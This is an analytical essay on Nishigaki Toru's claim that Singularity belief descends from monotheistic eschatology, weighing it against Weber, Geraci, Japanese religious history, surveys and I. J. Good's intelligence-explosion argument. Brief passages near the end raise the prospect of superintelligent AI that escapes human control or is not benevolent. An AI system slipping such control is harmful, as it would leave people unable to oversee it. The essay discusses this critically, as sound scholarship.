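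The argument resembles the one in Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), but Weber's is more indirect. Calvin warned believers against looking for outward signs of their election. Many of his followers found the uncertainty unbearable, and their pastors advised them to work steadily at their callings. In time they came to see disciplined work and the profit it brought as a sign of grace. Because they also disapproved of luxury, they saved and reinvested. Weber's Calvinists grew rich, but they would have condemned the worship of money as idolatry. Weber also thought that by his own day capitalism no longer needed religious support. Nishigaki therefore has to explain how predestination still influences research laboratories a century later, and Yamamoto's summary does not include an explanation.

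Economists have also found little support for Weber's thesis. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but that better schooling could account for the difference. Davide Cantoni found that Protestantism had no effect on the growth of 272 cities in German lands between 1300 and 1900. Most German Protestants were Lutherans, so neither result is strong evidence about predestination in particular. The American prosperity gospel is closer than Calvinism to a religion that promises wealth to the faithful. It grew mainly out of Pentecostal revivals and the positive-thinking movement.

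Finally, Nishigaki argues that progressivism has entered a phase in which society splits into a few successful people and many poor ones. In his view, the poor majority need something to rely on, and the Singularity hypothesis is starting to serve them as a "new mystical story".

The available evidence on public opinion counts against Nishigaki's account of the Singularity as a consolation for the poor. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, the year *AI genron* was published, for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Among people with household incomes above $100,000, 59 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 33 per cent of those below $30,000. Support for AI is not the same as belief in the Singularity, but if the poor took comfort in the Singularity, one would expect them to support AI more than the rich do. The people who buy tickets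 to Singularity summits and invest in life extension are mostly well off, and Nishigaki's account of elite ambition describes them better than his account of consolation does.

### Is this eschatology?

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of history, including judgement and salvation. In Yamamoto's account of the chapter, Nishigaki speaks repeatedly of salvation but does not mention the last judgement, the resurrection or the end of the world. His three explanatory ideas are creation, logos and election. Salvation connects them to eschatology, since a God with a plan of salvation is leading history towards a conclusion. Describing his reading of the Singularity as eschatological therefore goes one step beyond his own vocabulary.

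Linking the Singularity to apocalyptic religion is a reasonable step and would strengthen Nishigaki's case. Apocalyptic religion shares the forecast's most distinctive features, its date, its sudden break with the past and its promise that people will escape death, which creation, logos and election do not explain. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes the belief in transcendent computers and mind uploading directly to Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs.

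Philosophers had argued about the same step long before, in connection with progress. Karl Löwith held in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern faith in progress is Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the two have different structures, because in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, while believers in progress extrapolate from what people are already doing. Kurzweil's forecast has elements of both, since he extrapolates from existing technology but then expects a rupture.

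The rupture also has a secular source. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, reports that most authors trace the idea of superintelligence to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat humans at all intellectual work would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not depend on a creator, a chosen group or a plan.

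By 2026 Nishigaki was giving a shorter account. In the GLOBE+ interview he still says that computing developed in the West with a Jewish and Christian worldview and Greek logic, but he applies this to computers in general, whereas the chapter was about transhumanism. He does not mention salvation, the chosen, the Trinity or Calvin. The first two chapter headings of *AI jinruigaku* in the National Diet Library's record concern brain-like computers and Japan's failure in digital technology. Neither heading refers to religion, nor does Kodansha's description of the book. Nishigaki has clearly kept the ideas of a creator and logos, but it is uncertain whether the new book repeats the longer argument.

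### The machine as oracle

Nishigaki draws a political warning from this history. AI is a machine, so someone can manipulate it in secret. If its operators present it as a quasi-person and persuade the public to receive its output as the word of God, he calls this a skilful form of religious rule for the twenty-first century. He adds that a religion which began by rescuing the poor and oppressed later served to destroy cultures around the world and to exploit people of colour with great cruelty. He fears that myths about AI could also come to serve destruction and exploitation, and warns readers about the ignorance and greed of AI specialists.

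An oracle is useful to its keepers because nobody can hold it to account, a point Nishigaki had worked out in his fourth chapter. There he considers the view that people are responsible for a choice if they could have chosen otherwise. On this view an AI cannot be responsible, because it follows its algorithm and has no such freedom. Yet someone dealing with a network of humans and AIs may not know which of them is talking. An investor who loses money can say that he bought on the AI's advice. In a large organisation, human judgement and machine processing become impossible to separate, and Nishigaki thinks the concept of responsibility may then collapse. A few people can then use AI to satisfy their wish to dominate while nobody questions the harm it does. He worries especially that systems that sort and label people could serve as a cover for racial discrimination.

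Yamamoto takes the warning further, pointing out that AI already helps to assess people's credit and judge whether offenders will reoffend, and that a program trained on biased records can entrench the bias without anyone intending it. Some people will also mistake the output for an oracle without anyone planning to deceive them.

A British scandal involving neither AI nor religion shows how this can happen. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators after Horizon, an accounting program supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches. Often no money was missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and the accused had no access to the system. The danger Nishigaki describes is therefore real, but ordinary deference to machines and an institution's wish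 to protect itself are enough to produce it, so his warning does not depend on his argument about the Trinity.

Monotheism even offers an argument against the oracle. Kohara Katsuhiro, a theologian at Doshisha University, writes in *一神教と多神教をめぐるディスコースとリアルポリティーク* ("Discourse and Realpolitik on Monotheism and Polytheism") that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all forbid idolatry, and that the ban covers the ideas and images people make as well as statues. By that standard, a machine is an idol if its owners pass off its output as the word of God. Kohara also analyses Japanese talk of monotheism and polytheism as a case of East and West stereotyping each other, so any claim about what monotheism as such produces needs care.

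The collapse of responsibility is avoidable, too. Nishigaki's view that machines are heteronomous, with rules set from outside, implies that responsibility stays with people. A legislature can make whoever deploys a system liable for the damage it does, just as an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake. Courts then don't need to work out which part of a decision came from the machine.

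### Amplifying intelligence

In the book's last chapter, Nishigaki proposes that we give up building AI as an independent mind and instead build an "intelligence amplifier" that strengthens people's own power to live. Yamamoto agrees entirely, and adds that the public first has to learn what AI can and cannot do. Nishigaki's account of democracy in the GLOBE+ interview suggests what this would mean in politics. He says that because people's experiences lead them to different hypotheses, they have to talk, look for common ground and settle on the best answer for the time being. A machine could supply facts and objections for that discussion, but people would end the discussion if they treated the machine as an oracle.

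The idea has a respectable history in engineering. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect".

Intelligence amplification is closer to the Singularity than Nishigaki would like. In a 1993 essay, Vinge named it as one of the routes to the Singularity, and in some ways an easier one than AI. Kurzweil, too, regards the merger of people with their machines as an expansion of human intelligence. Nishigaki therefore needs a way to distinguish a person amplified by a machine from one taken over by it. His best criterion is that the amplified person keeps the initiative.

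That is hardest to check in the cases that worried him in his fourth chapter. A good amplifier blends its work with its user's thinking, so even the user may not be able to say afterwards which ideas were hers. If a doctor accepts a program's diagnosis in 98 cases out of 100, her records will look the same whether she weighed each one or just clicked "agree". To find out which she did, the hospital would have to test her, for example by slipping in some wrong diagnoses to see whether she catches them.

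## How much the religious history explains

A reader who accepts Nishigaki's history could conclude that Singularity belief descends from monotheism, that it is foreign to Japan, or that it is false, but each conclusion needs its own evidence. A belief with Christian origins can still take hold in Japan, and its origins don't determine whether it is true.

### Resemblance and descent

Fujiwara Satoko, a scholar of religion at the University of Tokyo, objects to arguments like Nishigaki's in her slides *AI時代の宗教と宗教学* ("Religion and Religious Studies in the Age of AI"). She agrees that the superintelligent machine of popular debate resembles the one all-knowing, all-powerful God, but the resemblance does not show that one idea came from the other. She adds that Christians have also held the opposite view, that a machine will never have a soul unless God gives it one. A version of this view is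 the first objection Alan Turing answers in his 1950 paper on thinking machines. If Christianity can explain both the belief in godlike machines and the denial of it, it is a weak explanation of either.

To show that Singularity belief descends from monotheistic eschatology, a historian needs some evidence that the idea passed from one to the other. For example, a forecaster may have read the religious source, or the belief may be common where the religion is common and rare elsewhere.

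Geraci lists many similarities between what he calls "apocalyptic AI" and ancient apocalyptic religion. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, break the belief into four parts. Its adherents separate mind from body, resent having bodies that learn slowly and die, expect a glorious new world of computation, and hope to enter it by moving their minds into machines. In the ancient apocalypses, God defeats evil and gives the faithful glorified bodies for life in his kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect a kind of resurrection, in which future computers simulate dead people so exactly that the copies are as good as the originals. Kurzweil has said he hopes to bring back his father this way.

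Geraci also notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. These statements are better evidence than Kurzweil's ancestry because they show what he thinks. But Geraci also observes that nearly all these authors reject the Jewish and Christian God and use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. A writer can use religious language to promote a conclusion he reached by extrapolating a trend.

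Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil with American evangelicals of his own time. The best example is Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold in the millions. Jesus had said that "this generation" would see the end, and Lindsey took him to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. Counting a generation as forty years, he expected the end by about 1988. Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the world to change completely within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil also discusses a suggestion that advanced civilisations leave this universe for a new one. This reminds Cole-Turner of the rapture, in which Christ lifts believers off the earth.

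Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about almost everything else. In Lindsey's account, God brings about the end, and people can only choose whether to believe. Lindsey regards technology mostly as a way for sinful humans to do more damage, whereas Kurzweil expects it to save them. They also differ about what is wrong with people. Rick Warren, another bestselling pastor whom Cole-Turner discusses, denies that anyone will ever become a god and expects God to improve believers' characters, while Kurzweil wants longer lives and faster minds. Lindsey expects the dead to be judged, and Kurzweil's future has no counterpart to this. The philosopher Okinaga makes a similar point in *第79回学術大会 パネル発表要旨集* (2020), a collection of abstracts from the Japanese Association for Religious Studies (日本宗教学会). He calls transhumanism a kind of inversion of Christianity, because its followers seek eternity by enlarging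 the self, while Christians seek it through devotion to God.

### Joachim's third age

The chain of ideas that Yamamoto reports from *AI genron* jumps from the early church to the Enlightenment. Joachim of Fiore, an abbot in southern Italy who died in 1202, could fill part of the gap. He divided history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Holy Spirit, in which contemplative monks would matter more than the clergy. His followers counted 42 generations of thirty years and dated the third age to 1260. Löwith and the political philosopher Eric Voegelin argued that modern believers in progress adopted this pattern. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced a line from medieval monks, including Joachim, to the builders of AI.

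Joachim would support Nishigaki's argument better than the Council of Nicaea, because he divided history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity, and expected perfection to come within it. There is also written evidence that his idea reached the Enlightenment. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), Gotthold Ephraim Lessing mentioned the medieval enthusiasts and their three ages, and thought their mistake was to expect the third too soon. But this evidence stops two centuries before Kurzweil, who has six epochs and gets his date for the Singularity from computer performance. Joachim's scheme also fits badly with Nishigaki's idea of election, since the clergy lose their importance in the third age.

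Transhumanism also has a more recent link to Christian thought. The biologist Julian Huxley, who made the word "transhumanism" known in 1957, was a friend of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. However, he recalled that the two had been working along parallel lines long before they met, so even here the religious idea may have encouraged the secular one without producing it.

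In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) traces modern thinking about AI to Western religious culture and to existential aspirations that all humans share. He compares the religious part to a "grammar", a pattern of thought that people follow without noticing it. This explains how an atheist engineer could think in Christian patterns. But people learn such patterns from others, so a historian would still want to know who passed them to whom. The shared aspirations also weaken the case for religious influence. China's First Emperor sent expeditions in search of an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christianity existed. If people everywhere want to escape death, some of the likeness between Kurzweil's ideas and the apocalypses could have arisen without religious inheritance.

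Islam offers a rough test of whether belief in one God is enough to produce Singularity belief. Muslims believe in one creator, a last judgement and the resurrection of the dead. Ishida Yuri discussed Islam, which Nishigaki had left out, at the conference of the Japanese Association for Religious Studies (日本宗教学会). She noted that Saudi Arabia had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia and that the United Arab Emirates had appointed a minister for AI, and she treated both as economic policy. Muslim writers who ask whether an AI can count as a person look for the answer in the Qur'an. Neither development looks much like Singularity belief, so if religion did produce that belief in America, the cause must have been something more specific than monotheism.

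### Is the hope foreign to Japan?

It is hard to find a passage where Nishigaki makes this claim outright. The nearest is in an earlier book, *ビッグデータと人工知能* ("Big Data and Artificial Intelligence"), which Uemura Toshifumi quotes in *エコロジー神学と人工知能* ("Theology of Ecology and AI", 2019). There Nishigaki says that a universalism cultivated in the Jewish and Christian tradition and a strong idealism that tries to realise logical truth on earth lie behind the idea of a machine that thinks like a person. He adds that a monotheistic idealism underlies the internet and AI. These statements are about the idea's origins, and a Japanese person could accept them and still share the hope. But Nishigaki also thinks that Japan's AI makers in the 1980s adopted the technology and ignored the ideas behind it, which suggests he believes Japan never absorbed those ideas.

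Geraci contrasts the two cultures more directly. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in manufactured things as well as in trees and rocks. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them. In 1928 the biologist Nishimura Makoto exhibited a golden automaton that looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Mori Masahiro wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that a culture can welcome intelligent machines without expecting them to bring an apocalypse.

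Geraci's examples show that religion can affect how people receive robots, but not that Japanese people reject superintelligence. Priests in Japan also bless building sites and new cars, so blessing a robot need not reflect a distinctive belief about robots. Geraci acknowledges that Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever become conscious. In Buddhist thought everything has the Buddha-nature, so a robot can have it without being intelligent.

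The contrast with "animist" Japan has also spread partly by repetition. Moro Shigeki, a scholar of Buddhism, traced the label "techno-animism" in the abstracts of the Japanese Association for Religious Studies (日本宗教学会). The anthropologist Anne Allison used it for Japanese pop culture, other academics took it up, and the engineering association IEEE then used it in its ethics guidelines to explain why robots are so widespread in Japan. Fujiwara describes a European conference talk on Mindar, an android of the bodhisattva Kannon that preaches at a Kyoto temple. Afterward, a listener called Mindar merely frightening and said that Japan must be an animist country if people could worship it. Fujiwara suspects that people reach for a religious tradition to explain what feels strange to them. Nishigaki may be explaining Californian belief in the Singularity in the same way.

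Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, made a related objection in an interview with Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*. She said that people in the West like to think of themselves as rational and secular, and that they generalize superficially about the "animism" of other cultures while overlooking their own. She also dislikes the question of which religion is most likely to accept AI, because it treats each religion as uniform.

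Comparative surveys give the stereotype little support. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype implies. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo, so the sample did not represent any country well. The questions were also about robots, and someone can dislike robots and still expect machines to outthink people.

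Some Japanese engineers have certainly expected AI to surpass humans. In a 2017 conversation for Kyoto University's magazine, Kanade Takeo, who became a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled hearing the term "artificial intelligence" in a lecture as a student in the late 1960s, more than a decade before he moved to America. He thought at once that it was achievable and would obviously surpass humans, because a human being is a physical entity with electrical and chemical signals moving around inside. Many people around him disagreed. Some argued that a computer might manage chess but never shogi, because it could not understand the "Japanese" idea of capturing an enemy piece and making it an ally. Kanade recalled that this argument persuaded quite a lot of people, though shogi programs have since beaten the best professionals.

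Nishigaki could reply that Kanade learned an American discipline and absorbed its assumptions. That may be true, but it would mean that a person can acquire the belief by studying the discipline, without a monotheistic upbringing. The roboticist Ishiguro Hiroshi of Osaka University went further than Kanade. Uemura reports that he was astonished to hear Ishiguro tell students, in a 2018 television lecture, that humans should give up being organic and become inorganic.

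In *The Age of Superintelligence*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama of Japan's National Institute of Informatics treat superintelligence as a realistic technical prospect. They define it by a formula: for every cognitive test Γ there is a model M whose score is at least as good as the human score, or a system that can build such a model in finite time. Because a different model may pass each test, the definition does not require one mind that knows everything, which is what a reader of Nishigaki would expect believers to want. They predict that superintelligence will lead to a "broken communism", in which its owners rule everybody else, and this hardly resembles heaven. However, they take much of their framework from Western writers, including Kurzweil.

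Japan has its own end-time traditions. Japanese Buddhists divided the time after the Buddha's death into three periods, and in the last, *mappō*, his teaching loses its power to bring people to enlightenment. Many believed that *mappō* had begun in 1052. In 1007 the statesman Fujiwara no Michinaga had buried sutras on a mountain to preserve them for the coming of Maitreya, the next Buddha, whom tradition expects in 5.67 billion years. Like Joachim's scheme, this one has three ages, but each age is worse than the one before, and the end is too far off for any engineer to hope to see.

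Newer movements expected the end much sooner. Ōmoto, which Deguchi Nao founded in 1892, announced the reconstruction of the world, and some members expected it around 1921. Aum Shinrikyō, the group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited young scientists, promised them superhuman powers and added Armageddon from the Book of Revelation to its Buddhism. Some Japanese believers thus held apocalyptic hopes of foreign origin well before *AI genron* appeared.

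Fujiwara's account further weakens the comparison with Christianity. She says traditional Christianity and Buddhism placed salvation in the next life, whereas Japan's new religions promised an end to poverty, sickness and conflict in this one. Kurzweil is closer to the new religions on this point. Nakayama Miki, the founder of Tenrikyō, taught that people could live to 115 free of illness, but this similarity does not show that Kurzweil's ideas come from Tenrikyō.

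### What an origin can disprove

Even if Nishigaki is right that belief in the Singularity descends from monotheistic eschatology, the forecast could still be true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler saw an image of the Trinity in the heavens, with the sun as the Father, the sphere of stars as the Son and the space between them as the Holy Spirit. This helped to convince him that the sun belonged at the centre. Astronomers kept his laws of planetary motion because they describe how the planets move.

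A genealogical argument explains or discredits a belief by its origin. It has force when the believer holds the belief because of an influence that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Bayes' rule shows how much force it has. Let *S* be the claim that the Singularity will happen and *B* the fact that many engineers believe it. Learning *B* multiplies the odds of *S* by P(*B* | *S*)/P(*B* | not *S*). If their culture would have led the engineers to believe in the Singularity whatever the facts, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. Their belief is then not evidence for or against *S*, and the odds go back to what the other evidence supports.

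In *AI vs IQ*, the philosopher Stephen Cave says he was once sceptical about the Singularity, largely because of the "quasi-religious awe" around it, which reminded him of Paul's promise that the mortal would put on immortality. He later decided that ancient fantasies about an event do not rule it out. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it, but they also dreamed for centuries of perpetual-motion machines, which physics rules out. How long people have dreamed of something therefore does not indicate whether it will happen.

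A belief's religious origins matter most where other evidence is thin, as it is for the date of the Singularity. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and a critic may suspect that his hope of living to see the Singularity influenced his calculation. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this kind of bias in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no tendency for forecasters to put it just before their own deaths, but more than a third had put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were writing in. This is a stronger reason to doubt the dates than a religious origin could be, because it suggests that many forecasters chose a comfortable interval instead of measuring progress.

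### An explosion without a creator

I. J. Good came from a Jewish family in London, so he would fit Nishigaki's list of Jewish computer scientists, yet his argument that machines would design ever better machines needs no religious premise. In the passage that Cole-Turner quotes, Good concludes that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

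The argument can fail, but only for technical reasons. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last. If the first machine designed a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If the gains held steady at 10 per cent, there would be no such ceiling. The outcome also depends on speed. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. Unlike Kurzweil's exponential curve, this would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but physical limits would stop the process long before then. Finding out which case is realistic requires studying chips, experiments and algorithms.

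Nishigaki can deny the starting point, as he does in his earlier chapters. That denial is harder to defend now that machines prove new theorems, and the history of monotheism does not strengthen it. Kanade usefully asks people in such debates to separate whether machines can do something, whether people want them to do it, and whether they should. Religious history may explain a great deal about what people want machines to do and what machines should do, but it cannot show what machines can do.

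### Which futures people imagine

The best defence of Nishigaki's chapter is that religious habits affect which futures people imagine and whom they trust to bring them about. Good's argument predicts a very capable machine but doesn't address whether it would be kind. Vinge thought such a machine would be no more a tool for humans than humans are tools for rabbits. Others are sure that it will be kind. In the collection of essays that Cave reviewed, the cosmologist Frank Tipler argued for the "inevitable goodness" of the Singularity, though most contributors followed David Hume in separating intelligence from values. Christians believe in a God who is both all-knowing and perfectly good, and a person who grew up with that idea may expect a very intelligent machine to be good too. A designer who made this mistake might neglect safety.

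Religious habits may also affect what gets funded. Geraci argues that hidden theologies influence why governments and companies fund robotics, and he counts the founding of Singularity University in California among the results. Geraci and Robinson report Syed Mustafa Ali's objection that Geraci overlooked race and colonialism, which Nishigaki does at least bring in. To find out how strong any of these influences is, researchers would have to ask people. Fujiwara recommends this for the related question of when people regard an AI as having a mind and whether their answer varies with their faith.

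On 10 September 2026 Kodansha, the publisher of *AI genron*, posted a review of a Japanese book about superintelligence on its website, under a headline saying that superintelligence will not destroy humanity. According to the summary, it is time to "redesign" civilisation, and the book offers decision-makers a Japanese strategy and principles for humans and AI to live together.

Nishigaki's fifth chapter makes it easy to see eschatology in the summary, which has a threatened end, a decisive moment and a new order to follow. But the summary mentions no God or salvation and draws its authority from policy and design, and a follower of Ōmoto would have recognised the pattern as readily as a reader of Revelation. Whether superintelligence would spare humanity depends on how well people can control it, which we can't learn from religious history. The history is more useful as a warning about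 the phrase "the time has come", because readers who feel that an age is ending may give too much authority to whoever offers to plan the next one. An official who reads the book should ask who would do the redesigning and what Japan would lose by waiting.
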